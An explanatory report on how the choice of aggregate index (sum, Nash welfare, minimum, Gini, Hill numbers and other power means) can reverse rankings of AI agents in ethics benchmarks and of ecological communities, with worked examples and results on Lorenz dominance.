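# How the choice of aggregate index changes which agent behaviours count as good

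## What an aggregate index is and how two of them can disagree

An aggregate index is a formula that turns a list of results into a single number. Examples include a country's average income and a final grade calculated from a student's marks. Artificial intelligence researchers use such formulas in most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. An ethics benchmark may record how a system treats several people, or how often it commits several kinds of harm, and its designers must then choose a formula to combine these results into one score. Two formulas that both look sensible can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, in which case the choice of formula determines which system counts as better behaved.

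In this report, an agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a program playing a game or a language model assigning work. An agent's outcome vector is the list of results it produces, with one entry per person, species, harm type or task. A ranking reversal occurs when two indices put the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

### From recorded actions to one score

MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games, illustrates how an ethics score is built. In each scene, the agent picks one of the available actions, which annotators have already labelled for deception, killing, stealing and other wrongs. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each scene in which the agent breaks a rule adds one to its count, and the counts are scaled so that an agent picking at random scores 100. Higher scores are worse. Over ten test games, an agent trained only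 to win game points scored 197 for trespassing, 162 for killing and 130 for spying. These scores form part of an outcome vector, which has one entry per kind of harm. The single score for all violations together was also 162.

In other benchmarks the entries belong to the parties affected. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for two parties, such as rival defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each party has two possible actions, so there are four possible outcomes, and each outcome gives each party a payoff between −10 and 10. The chosen actions determine the outcome. A welfare formula, which is the aggregate index here, then turns the two payoffs into one number, and the model earns a point if no other outcome in that scenario has a higher number. The published score is the percentage of points earned, so someone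 who reads only that score will not see the index.

In reinforcement learning, the number also changes what the agent does. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the goal is to find the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. One common method, the policy gradient, weights each action by how much better things went afterwards than expected (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, 2026). This makes an action more probable if things went better than expected and less probable if they went worse. If the reward is an aggregate index of how several people fared, training pushes the policy towards whichever reachable outcome vector scores highest on that index.

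### One example and four formulas

Suppose agent A leaves three people with outcomes of 10, 10 and 1, and agent B leaves them with 6 each, where higher numbers are better.

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's outcomes, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, or their mean, which gives the same ranking as long as the number of people, n, is fixed. Nash welfare is the product of the outcomes, x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, or its nth root, the geometric mean. It falls towards zero if anyone is left with nothing. Minimum welfare, sometimes called Rawlsian or egalitarian welfare, is the outcome of the worst-off person, min(x₁, …, xₙ). All three belong to the power means, a family of averages that *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses to compare policies that affect several groups of people.

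The Gini coefficient measures only how unequal the shares are. To calculate it, take every ordered pair of people, add up the absolute differences between their outcomes, and divide by 2n² times the mean outcome:

G = Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ| / (2n² × mean)

For agent A, the differences add up to 36 and the divisor is 2 × 9 × 7 = 126, so G is about 0.29. For agent B, G is 0.

| Index | A: (10, 10, 1) | B: (6, 6, 6) | Ranked first |
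|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare (sum) | 21 | 18 | A |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | about 4.6 | 6 | B |
| Minimum welfare | 1 | 6 | B |
| Gini coefficient (lower is more equal) | about 0.29 | 0 | B |

The ranking reverses because the third person's loss has a different weight in each formula. In a sum, a point is worth the same whoever gets it, so the 8 extra points that A gives the first two people outweigh the 5 that the third person loses. A product depends on proportional changes. Two people gain two thirds each and the third loses five sixths, so the product falls by more than half. The first two people's gains have no effect on the minimum. If a learning agent switched from B's behaviour to A's, training would reinforce the switch if the reward were the sum, which rises by 3, and suppress it if the reward were the minimum, which falls by 5.

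Whether the indices disagree depends on how badly off the third person is under A. Let A give that person t, with the other two still at 10. A has the higher sum for any t from zero up, since 20 + t is always more than B's 18. It has the higher Nash welfare when 100t exceeds B's 216, so from about t = 2.2 upwards, and the higher minimum only when t exceeds 6. At t = 4, then, A ranks first on the sum and on Nash welfare, while B ranks first on the minimum. Above 6, A gives all three people more than B does, so no index that rises with each person's outcome can rank B first.

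The Gini coefficient needs more care than the other three. Its highest possible value in a group of n is (n − 1)/n, which is two thirds among three people and comes near 1 only in large groups. It also ignores how much there is to share. Both (6, 6, 6) and (1, 1, 1) score 0, so an agent could earn a perfect score by leaving everyone equally badly off. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by reporting (1 − Gini) × return on investment. In its benchmark, a language model assigns tasks one after another to 12 recipients. The Gini coefficient is calculated from the number of tasks each recipient has received, and the return is the number of successful tasks divided by the cost of all attempts. In the example, multiplying (1 − Gini) by the sum instead of the return gives 15 for A and 18 for B.

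### What the formulas take for granted

Utilitarian welfare and minimum welfare both rely on one person's points being comparable with another's. Suppose someone records the third person's outcome in units a tenth of the size, so that A's vector becomes (10, 10, 10) and B's becomes (6, 6, 60). B now leads on the sum, 72 to 30, and A leads on the minimum, 10 to 6. Both rankings have flipped, although nobody is better or worse off. The products are 1,000 and 2,160, in the same ratio as before, so the Nash ranking does not change. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) applies this invariance to the price of anarchy, a measure of how much a group loses when each member acts selfishly. In its example game, rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy under the utilitarian sum but not under Nash welfare.

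Nash welfare depends instead on where zero is set. Adding 10 to everyone's outcome leaves the rankings by sum and by minimum unchanged, but the products become 4,400 for A and 4,096 for B, so A now ranks above B. Negative outcomes are a worse problem, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Cobben and colleagues therefore subtract each party's lowest payoff in the game before multiplying. Mohamed and colleagues add a fixed amount to returns in the one game where they need it and count anything still negative as zero. They also add 1 to every entry before taking the geometric mean and subtract 1 afterwards. These adjustments are reasonable, but each is a further choice that can affect a close ranking.

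A policy's score can also depend on whether rewards are averaged over episodes before or after the index is applied. Suppose a policy gives all of a benefit worth 10 to one of two people, chosen by a fair coin in every episode, and the index is the minimum. Averaging first gives each person 5, so the score is 5. Taking the minimum of each episode and then averaging gives 0. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) states that the order makes no difference for linear formulas such as the sum, but can change which policy is best when the formula is nonlinear. Kim and colleagues advise averaging first when a policy will run many times and its rewards accumulate, and applying the index first when people care about a single run. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before applying any index, so a group whose members take turns at a burdensome job scores differently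 from one in which the same members always do it.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that when only one person is affected, the sum and the minimum both equal that person's own outcome. The choice of index becomes a moral question only when there are several people whose interests can conflict.

Most benchmark designers rank by the arithmetic mean, which *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the prevailing approach, repeating an earlier description of it as resting on "unspoken utilitarian principles". In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that plain accuracy is already a welfare function, one in which every user gains one unit from a correct prediction and has equal weight. For example, a school might use a model to choose students for extra help with an exam. By maximising accuracy,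 the school maximises the number of successes, regardless of which students get the help or how much each would benefit from passing. Their argument establishes that an unweighted average is a choice about distribution, but not that a different choice would change any particular ranking.

Often a different index would not change the result. Cobben and colleagues found that the utilitarian, Nash and minimum formulas pick out the same best outcomes in 90% of their scenarios. All the exceptions come from Chicken, the game in which each side wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. For example, two players might get 3 each if both give way, 5 and 1 if only one does, and 0 each if neither does. The sum is 6 whether one or both give way, but the minimum (3 against 1) and the product (9 against 5) are higher when both do. Because the formulas agreed so widely, the paper's main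 results include only the utilitarian score. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well language models handle long texts, combines three category scores by the harmonic mean, which penalises a low score heavily. Replacing it with the arithmetic or the geometric mean moved none of the 26 models by more than three places.

### Three places where an index acts

A developer can use an index as a training objective, as a rule for choosing among trained agents, or as a published score. The same formula may serve all three purposes, but its consequences differ for each, and so does the evidence that would reveal them.

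When used as a training objective, the index shapes what the agent learns. Kim and colleagues warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to the choice of index. To find out whether this is true in a given setting, researchers have to train separate agents under each index and compare their behaviour.

A selection rule decides which trained agent goes into use without changing how agents learn. Mohamed and colleagues trained many candidate configurations, picked one winner by the group's total return and one by Nash welfare, fixed both choices, and retrained each from scratch on eight new random seeds. Evidence that the rule matters has to come from comparing a pool of candidates. Changing the rule gives people a different agent only if the indices pick different winners, and no agent's training objective changes either way.

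A published score can be recalculated from old logs in an afternoon, so this kind of evidence is the easiest to collect. It is also the least informative about behaviour, since a new formula cannot change what any agent did. It can affect later agents only if developers or buyers act on the new ranking. For example, the developers of the agent that scored 162 for violations in MACHIAVELLI rewarded it for game points alone, and the ethics score played no part in its training. Mujtaba and colleagues also report on a version trained with a penalty for actions that a classifier predicted to be harmful. It scored 106 for violations, close to random play, and its average game points fell only from 29.7 to 27.7.

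A result about using a measure at one stage may not hold at another. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. They independently varied three things: the formula used in training, the criterion for choosing among saved versions of a model, and the measure used to judge the chosen version. When they chose a version after training had run in full, choosing by the final measure often did at least as well as choosing by a training-style formula. When the same criterion also decided when to stop training, and therefore which versions existed to choose from, that pattern changed substantially, and choosing by the final measure could do worse.

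Ecology is a useful comparison because ecologists have long had several indices of diversity and have studied how they disagree. *Choosing and using diversity indices* (Morris, Caruso and colleagues, 2014) compared six of them on 60 German grassland plots and concluded that they are "not interchangeable", even though most can be converted into Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare species.

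## What ecologists found when different diversity indices ranked the same communities

An ecologist comparing two meadows starts by listing the species in each and the share of individuals belonging to each species. A diversity index turns each list into one number, much as a welfare formula turns several people's outcomes into a score. Three indices are especially common, and they give very different weight to rare species.

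Species richness is the number of species present. A species with a single individual adds as much to it as a species with thousands. Shannon entropy and the Simpson index also take the shares into account. If pᵢ is the share of species i, then

Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Simpson index: λ = Σ pᵢ²

Shannon entropy, H, measures how uncertain an observer would be about the species of an individual picked at random. The term −ln pᵢ measures how surprising it would be to pick species i, which is greater for rarer species, and H is the average surprise. The Simpson index, λ, is the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to the same species. It rises as a few species become dominant, so ecologists often report 1 − λ, the Gini–Simpson index, which rises with diversity. This is a different formula from the Gini coefficient of inequality.

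### Hill numbers

These indices come in different units. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), compares a community of 16 equally common species with one of 8. It is natural to call the first twice as diverse, yet its Shannon entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is 4 against 3. Jost's remedy is to ask how many equally common species would produce the observed value of the index. The answer is a Hill number, named after the ecologist who introduced the family in 1973. The Hill number of order q is

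D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₛ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where s is the number of species. At q = 0 every term in the bracket equals 1, so D is species richness. At q = 2 it is 1/λ. At q = 1 the outer exponent would require dividing by zero, but the formula approaches a limit there, which is e^H. As q grows without bound, only the most common species matters and D approaches 1 divided by its share.

Converting the indices to Hill numbers shows that some of their disagreements are only differences of unit. The Simpson index, its inverse and the Gini–Simpson index all convert to the same Hill number, so they cannot rank two communities differently once the reader knows which direction means "more diverse". Units still affect ratios. Jost illustrates this with 11,696 fruit-feeding butterflies from the canopy and understory of a South American rain forest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as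 common in its preferred layer as in the other. One popular measure of similarity divides the average diversity of two communities by their pooled diversity. With the raw Gini–Simpson index, the result was 0.95, which most readers would take to mean that the layers were nearly identical. The matching Hill number gave 0.59, close to the 0.5 that two communities with no species in common would score.

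The remaining disagreements come from q. Suppose community A has one species with 50% of the individuals and ten with 5% each, while community B has five species with 20% each.

| Order q | Related index | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Species richness | 11 | 5 | A |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | about 6.3 | 5 | A |
| 2 | Simpson index | about 3.6 | 5 | B |
| No upper limit | Share of the most common species | 2 | 5 | B |

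*Estimating Mean Rarity*, a guide to the MeanRarity software package for calculating Hill numbers, explains them as averages of rarity, where a species' rarity is 1 divided by its share of the individuals. In A, half the individuals belong to the dominant species, which has a rarity of 2, and the other half belong to species with a rarity of 20. The ordinary mean of 2 and 20 is 11, which is A's Hill number at q = 0. The geometric mean, about 6.3, is its Hill number at q = 1, and the harmonic mean, about 3.6, is its Hill number at q = 2. In B, every individual belongs to a species with a rarity of 5, so every kind of average is 5.

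Hill numbers are therefore power means with exponent 1 − q. Raising q lowers the exponent, which pulls A's average away from the rare species' 20 and towards the dominant species' 2. A lower exponent also pulls a welfare index towards its smallest entries, which belong to the worst-off people. In a Hill number, the smallest entries belong to the most common species, so a high q has no direct moral counterpart.

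If five of A's ten rare species die out and the other five take over their share, rising from 5% to 10% each, richness falls by 45%, from 11 to 6. The Hill number falls by 29% at q = 1, from 6.3 to 4.5, but by only 8% at q = 2, from 3.6 to 3.3. Someone monitoring the site with the Simpson index alone might not notice that nearly half its species had gone.

### Crossing profiles

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, recommend calculating the Hill number for every q and plotting the results as a curve, called the community's diversity profile. B's profile is a flat line at 5. A's profile starts at 11, drops below 5 at about q = 1.36 and then falls towards 2. A therefore ranks first for any q below the crossing, and B for any q above it. If one profile were higher than the other at every q, the choice of q would affect the size of the gap but not the ranking.

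Ecologists call two communities non-comparable if reasonable indices rank them in opposite orders. Pisces Conservation's *Diversity ordering*, a help page for ecological software, gives an example that Tóthmérész published in 1995. Community X has five species with 33, 29, 28, 5 and 5 individuals. Community Y has six, with 42, 30, 10, 8, 5 and 5. Y has the higher Shannon entropy (1.46 against 1.38) and X has the higher Gini–Simpson index (0.731 against 0.719). Both gaps are small and the communities look alike, so a reversal does not require communities as lopsided as A and B. Patil and Taillie argued in 1979 that such conflicts are inevitable when a single number summarises both the number of species and how evenly individuals are spread among them.

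Diversity ordering means checking whether two communities can be ranked at all before ranking them. One method is to compare their profiles. Another, which needs no q, is the right-tailed sum. This is the number of individuals left after excluding the most common species, then the two most common, and so on. X has more individuals left than Y after one species is excluded (67 against 58) and after two (38 against 28), but fewer after three (10 against 18). The order switches, so X and Y are non-comparable. A third community in the example, Z, has species with 32, 21, 16, 12, 9, 6 and 4 individuals. It has 68 left after one exclusion, 47 after two and 31 after three, and it stays ahead of both X and Y from there on, so it ranks first on every Hill number from q = 0 upwards.

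Even a complete profile depends on first deciding what counts as a separate entry. Leinster and Cobbold object that the common indices treat all species as having nothing in common, so that six species of barnacle count as much as six very different animals. Their own formula includes a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of species, and a species adds less to diversity if others like it are abundant. If A's ten rare species were close relatives with a similarity of 0.5 to one another, and all other pairs had a similarity of 0, A's diversity at q = 0 would be about 2.8 instead of 11. B would then overtake A even at q = 0, the order that gives rare species the most weight.

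### Comparisons in the field

Invented communities prove that reversals are possible. Field data are needed to find out whether they matter in practice, and the evidence is mixed.

In a 2021 guide to measuring diversity, Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree used wild bees from four sites to show how a researcher's decisions can drive the results of a comparison. The MeanRarity data contain 2,019 bees from 68 species, with fifteen half-hour transects at each site. The guide compares the sites by richness and by the Hill numbers that correspond to Shannon and Simpson, after adjusting for unequal sampling in three ways: equal effort (14 transects), equal numbers of bees (255) and equal coverage (95.7%), where coverage measures how complete a sample is. According to MeanRarity, the choice of index and the choice of adjustment could each alter how an ecologist interprets the data.

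We cannot use these four communities to estimate how often that happens, because the researchers chose them to demonstrate pitfalls in diversity comparison, according to a comment in *data-raw/DATASET.R*, the script that prepared the data.

Sampling also makes reversals in field data harder to interpret, because rare species are the easiest to miss and richness is the index that depends on them most. Roswell (2021), in *How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?*, points out that two ecologists could compare richness along the same gradient with the same techniques and find opposite patterns because one of them sampled more. If richness and the Simpson index rank two sites differently, the reversal may reflect a real difference in the balance of rare and common species, and so a disagreement about what diversity is, or it may arise only because rare species at one site went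 unrecorded.

In some experiments the indices largely agree. *Disease decreases variation in host community structure in an old-field grassland* describes plots that researchers sprayed with fungicide to suppress plant disease. Unsprayed plots had on average 1.2 more plant species than sprayed ones, and their Hill numbers for Shannon and Simpson were also generally higher, although the details varied by measure. In *Frequency of disturbance alters diversity, function, and underlying assembly mechanisms*, researchers disturbed bacterial communities from sludge at different rates. By day 35, the Hill numbers at q = 0, 1 and 2 were all highest at intermediate rates of disturbance.

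### Whether choosing q is a value judgement

If two profiles cross, collecting more data on the same communities will not change that unless the crossing was a sampling error. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, conclude that the choice of q is then a judgement about which aspects of diversity matter most, and that no value of q is right or wrong. In their example, a conservation biologist has to recommend which of two sites to open for development. One site has more species but a few of them dominate, and the other has fewer species in more even numbers. The profiles cross, so the first site is more diverse at low q and the second at high q. Newman and Peres-Neto generated the abundances with ChatGPT, which is acceptable for a thought experiment, but the example adds nothing to the field evidence.

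The Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, an international agreement of 2022, calls for countries to manage areas "of high biodiversity importance" to reduce losses. It acknowledges that there is no single definition of such areas and leaves countries to decide. A country that ranked its sites by richness could protect different places from one that used the Simpson index, and both could say they had complied. A developer who rewards an AI agent for conserving species also has to choose an index before training begins.

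Newman and Peres-Neto support their argument by calculating how much each species contributes to each index. Consider a community of ten species in which one has 70% of the individuals and the other nine have about 3.3% each. Richness counts all ten species equally. The dominant species contributes 0.25 to Shannon entropy and each rare one about 0.11, a ratio of roughly two to one. Their contributions to the Simpson index are 0.49 and 0.0011, so the dominant species counts more than 400 times as much as a rare one.

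From this they infer that a manager who followed the Simpson weights would prioritise dominant species. This is doubtful because the Simpson index measures concentration, so a species that contributes a lot to it lowers diversity. A manager who wanted to maximise Simpson diversity would try to reduce the dominant species' share, and would gain very little by saving a rare species. Still, the figures show that the indices differ greatly in how much each species can change the score.

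Newman and Peres-Neto class some methodological choices as technical, including corrections for unequal sampling and the requirement that pooling two equally diverse communities with no species in common should double the diversity. They treat how much a rare species ought to count as a question of values. They advise publishing whole profiles and explaining the commitments behind any single number. This makes the disagreement visible, but the biologist with two crossing profiles still has to choose a site. Where the measures broadly agree, as in *Disease decreases variation in host community structure in an old-field grassland*, people with different values can accept the same ranking.

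Jost gives q = 1 a special status because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency, whereas lower orders disproportionately favour rare species and higher orders favour common ones. This property makes q = 1 neutral only for someone who already accepts that a species should count in proportion to its numbers. A conservationist who thinks every species matters equally would choose richness instead.

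### Choosing q for a stated purpose

People usually measure diversity for a reason, and that reason can narrow the choice of index. Roswell, Harrison and Genung (2022), in *Biodiversity-ecosystem function relationships change in sign and magnitude*, tested which Hill numbers best track ecosystem function. They used 39 datasets, each covering many sites. Three recorded pollen delivered by wild bees, 32 the total mass of reef fish, and four the mass of trees in tropical forests. For each dataset, they calculated the sites' Hill numbers at orders from −9 to 11, in steps of 0.05, and looked for the order at which the logarithm of the Hill number correlated most strongly with the logarithm of the function.

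The most common best value was q = −0.5, which gives rare species even more influence than richness does. The mean R², the share of variation the correlation accounts for, was 0.445 at q = −0.5 and 0.381 for richness. At the orders for Shannon and Simpson, the average correlation did not differ significantly from zero. This gives ecologists who want an indicator of total function some reason to avoid those two indices, which are among the most widely used.

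In some communities, the choice of q also changed whether diversity correlated positively or negatively with ecosystem function. More diverse bee communities delivered more pollen at every value of q. Among the reef fish, diversity often had a weak negative correlation with total mass at high q, although almost all the datasets in the study showed a positive correlation for richness. In the forest on Barro Colorado Island, the correlation was negative at very low q and modestly positive above q = 1. Two ecologists using different values of q on the same data could therefore disagree about whether diverse sites perform better or worse.

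Using q = −0.5 as a measure of diversity faces a serious objection. Patil and Taillie held that diversity should not fall when individuals shift from a more common species to a rarer one, a variation on a principle that the economist Hugh Dalton proposed for income. Hill numbers of negative order break this rule because, for a given number of species, they are lowest when all species are equally common. Community A, which has 11 species, would have an "effective number of species" of about 12.9 at q = −0.5. Roswell and colleagues accept that some definitions of diversity exclude such measures, but defend them on the narrower ground that they carry more information about function.

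Hill numbers of very low order also succeed partly because they reflect the number of individuals. They depend almost entirely on the rarest species. If that species appears only once in a sample, its rarity equals the total number of individuals, so the index is close to a headcount. Roswell and colleagues chose functions that equal the number of individuals multiplied by the average contribution of each, so a headcount will track them well. *Species abundances surpass richness effects in the biodiversity-ecosystem function relationship*, which compared four Hill numbers as predictors of biomass production in marine fish, likewise found that abundance mattered more than richness.

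Roswell and colleagues found a different pattern for the average contribution per individual. The correlation was often positive at orders between 0 and 2, disappeared by about q = 0 and was typically negative below that. A manager who wants the greatest total mass of fish and one who wants larger fish would therefore have reason to choose different orders, even though both could call their goal ecosystem function.

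Stating a purpose can make part of the choice of q an empirical question, but someone still has to choose the purpose. In the sludge experiment, the Hill number at q = 2 rose with the total mass of bacteria and fell as the bacteria removed more organic carbon. A high score would therefore have been a good sign to an engineer who wanted more bacteria, but a warning to one who wanted cleaner water.

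## Mathematical results on when changing the index can reverse a ranking

Hill numbers and the three welfare formulas all belong to the power means, so much of the same mathematics applies to both. For n people with outcomes x₁ to xₙ, none of them negative, the power mean with exponent p is

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The formula gives utilitarian welfare at p = 1, approaches Nash welfare as p goes to 0, and approaches minimum welfare as p goes to negative infinity.

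Suppose again that agent A leaves three people with 10, 10 and 1, and agent B leaves them with 6 each.

| Exponent p | A: (10, 10, 1) | B: (6, 6, 6) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 7 | 6 | A |
| 0.5 | about 5.96 | 6 | B |
| 0 (geometric mean) | about 4.64 | 6 | B |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 2.5 | 6 | B |
| No lower limit (minimum) | 1 | 6 | B |

As p rises, the preference flips from B to A near p = 0.52. It flips only once because A's score rises steadily with p while B's stays at 6. *Entropy and Diversity: The Axiomatic Approach* (Leinster, 2021) proves that a power mean rises with p unless all the entries are equal. If A left the third person with 4 instead of 1, the flip would come at about p = −2.05, and B would rank first only below that value, where the index is closer to the minimum.

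The sensitivity that Kim and colleagues warn about can be abrupt. A developer who moved p from 0.51 to 0.53 would replace B with A, and the third person would drop from 6 to 1, even though A and B have almost equal scores at both values of p. Near-ties like this also allow a small set of policies to come close to the best score at every p.

### Axioms behind the power means

Economists justify the family with axioms, which are conditions that they think any reasonable index should meet. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) lists four:

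- Monotonicity: the index rises if someone gains and nobody loses.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which person gets which outcome.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: people who fare the same under both options have no effect on the ranking.
- The transfer principle: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the index, as long as the amount is less than half the gap between them.

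Any continuous index that meets the first three axioms ranks outcomes by a sum of the form w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ), with the same function w for everyone. If the ranking must also stay the same when everyone's outcomes change to a new common unit, w has to be a power or a logarithm. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, then standardises the scores. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) says two further axioms do this. One requires that multiplying every outcome by a constant multiplies the index by the same constant, and the other fixes the index's unit. Only the power means meet all the axioms. The last two axioms affect the size of a score but not the ranking. For example, a sum of square roots puts any two vectors in the same order as the power mean with p = 0.5.

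The transfer principle limits p to values below 1 (for harms, where lower is better, it limits p to values above 1). The sum and the minimum are borderline cases, because a transfer leaves the sum unchanged, and also the minimum if both people involved are better off than someone else. Nothing in the list determines which p below 1 to use.

Kim and colleagues write that the power means are the only class to satisfy several key axioms, "such as monotonicity, symmetry, and independence of scale". Those three are not enough by themselves, because the total multiplied by (1 − Gini) satisfies them, and the transfer principle too, but is not a power mean. It violates independence of unconcerned agents. Suppose one option gives two people 4 each, another gives them 2 and 8, and a third person fares the same either way. If the third person has 0, the scores are about 5.3 and 4.7, so the equal option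 ranks first. If the third person has 10, the scores are 14 and about 14.7, and the order reverses. Someone who cares only about the people affected by a decision will consider this a defect, but someone who cares about inequality across the whole group may not, since the third person's position is part of that inequality.

Stronger axioms can rule out every index but one. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) require that the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratio of each person's returns under the two policies. Together with monotonicity, symmetry and a continuity condition, this leaves only Nash welfare, provided that at least four actions are available in every state. The ratio condition rules out the sum, because changing one person's units can reverse the ranking by sum while leaving every ratio the same. A developer with good reason to think that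 people's returns are comparable need not accept this condition.

Mandal and Gan also prove a limit on how much anyone can lose if a developer maximises Nash welfare instead of the minimum. Under the policy with the highest Nash welfare, each of n people gets at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy with the highest minimum. The bound is tight, so in some settings a person gets little more than 1/n of that amount.

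*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the choice of index on which comparisons between people the designer can make. If differences in cost are comparable between people but levels are not, the paper's axioms lead to a weighted sum. If the designer can tell only who is worse off than whom, the axioms and a fairness condition lead to the minimum (or, for costs, to minimising the largest one). Replacing each outcome with its square root preserves the order of who is worse off than whom, but it changes the sums for A and B to about 7.32 and 7.35, so B overtakes A on the sum, while the minimum still ranks B first. If nothing is comparable between people, the remaining option is a product of each person's gains over a fixed benchmark, a form of Nash welfare.

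They apply this to households with solar panels on a grid that cannot take all their power. The operator could minimise the total power it turns away, minimise the largest cut to any household, or maximise the product of the amounts it accepts from each household. The third rule never cuts a household off completely. With suitable assumptions about the households' costs, these rules correspond to the sum, the minimum and Nash welfare, respectively. Their procedure replaces a vague choice between kinds of fairness with a more specific question about measurement, although the answer may still be uncertain.

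### When no reversal is possible

Sometimes a developer can avoid choosing an index because one outcome vector dominates the other. The standard test is generalised Lorenz dominance. For each vector, the developer keeps a running total of people's outcomes, starting with the worst-off person. One vector dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once.

| People included, from the worst-off upwards | A | B | Higher total |
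|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | B |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | B |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | A |

The running totals cross, so neither agent dominates. The first running total is the minimum and the last is the sum, so neither agent can dominate when those two indices rank the agents in opposite orders.

Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, state the Kakwani–Shorrocks theorem for averages of w(x), where w is any increasing concave function. "Concave" means that an extra point never adds more for a well-off person than for a badly-off one. One vector scores at least as high as another on every such average if and only if its running totals are never lower. Passing this test also guarantees a score at least as high on other indices that rise with people's outcomes, treat everyone alike and do not favour inequality, including the total multiplied by (1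 − Gini).

Capped sums help explain why the theorem holds. A capped sum counts each person's outcome only up to some level c. It equals the smallest value, over k from 0 to n, of the running total for the k worst-off people plus c for each of the others. If one vector's running totals are never lower than another's, its capped sums are never lower either, at any cap. On any finite set of outcomes, an increasing concave function equals a constant plus a sum of capped functions with positive weights, so the same holds for all the averages in the theorem.

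One agent can dominate another even if it leaves some people worse off. An agent that leaves people with 10, 4 and 3 has running totals of 3, 7 and 17, all below B's 6, 12 and 18. B therefore ranks first on every index in the class, even though one person gets 6 from B and would get 10 from the other agent.

Economists proved the result for equal totals first. In 1970 Atkinson showed that, for a fixed total income, comparing Lorenz curves gives the same ranking as unanimity among a broad class of welfare functions. The Lorenz curve, which Max Lorenz proposed in 1905, shows the share of income held by the poorest part of a population. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) describe Atkinson's result as surprising, because economists had regarded the curve mainly as a way of describing inequality. Shorrocks extended the criterion to unequal totals in 1983.

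The difference matters for A and B. The worst-off person has about 5% of the total under A and 33% under B. The two worst-off together have 52% under A and 67% under B. B's Lorenz curve is therefore higher throughout, and B would dominate if the totals were equal. But A produces 21 points and B only 18, and the generalised test also depends on the total.

Developers can use dominance to narrow down a set of policies before choosing an index. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) presents a method that keeps every policy that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. This set is usually much smaller than the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another, but someone still has to choose among the policies in it.

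If two sets of running totals cross, some index in the class will reverse the ranking, though possibly not one that anybody uses. Kribs, Pereira and Plosker (2012), in *Trumping and Power Majorization*, discuss the vectors (3, 3, 3, 9, 9, 9) and (2, 2, 6, 6, 10, 10), which both add up to 36. The first has the higher running total for the two worst-off people, 6 against 4, but the lower one for the three worst-off, 9 against 10. Yet the first has the higher power mean at every exponent below 1. A capped sum that counts each outcome only up to 6 reverses the order, giving 27 for the first vector and 28 for the second.

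We can see why the power means agree by multiplying every entry once by 5 and once by 7, which turns each vector into a list of twelve numbers. The first list's running totals are now never lower than the second's, so the first list dominates. Each list's power mean equals the original vector's power mean multiplied by the power mean of (5, 7). That second factor is the same for both vectors, so a power mean ranks the original vectors in the same order as the longer lists.

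Pereira and Plosker (2013), in *Dirichlet polynomials, Majorization, and Trumping*, restate Turgut's theorem on when a multiplier list like (5, 7) exists for two vectors with equal totals. One exists exactly when the first vector has a higher power mean at every exponent below 1, a lower power mean at every exponent above 1, and a higher value of −Σ xᵢ log xᵢ. A benchmark designer who has decided to use a power mean can therefore trust some rankings that fail the dominance test.

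These comparisons become harder when agents affect different numbers of people. The generalised Lorenz test then uses averages per person, which Trannoy and Weymark point out can lead to stark conclusions. For example, an average ranks one person at 6.1 above any number of people at 6. The sum avoids this, but it ranks nineteen people at 1 above three people at 6, and a large enough population with barely positive outcomes would outrank any smaller population. Trannoy and Weymark study a compromise that subtracts a critical level from each outcome before adding. With a critical level of 2, three people at 6 score 12, one person at 6.1 scores 4.1, and nineteen people at 1 score −19. A designer who uses this index has to justify the critical level as well as the formula.

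### Inequality measures and normalised scores

The Gini coefficient is outside the class of indices that dominance covers because it does not necessarily improve when people's outcomes do. Hall and colleagues illustrate this with two people whose costs are either (1, 2) or (3, 3). Both people pay less under the first option, but the Gini coefficient is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so a designer who minimised it would choose the option that is worse for both. The Jain index, the coefficient of variation and the Hoover index, three other measures of inequality, give the same ranking.

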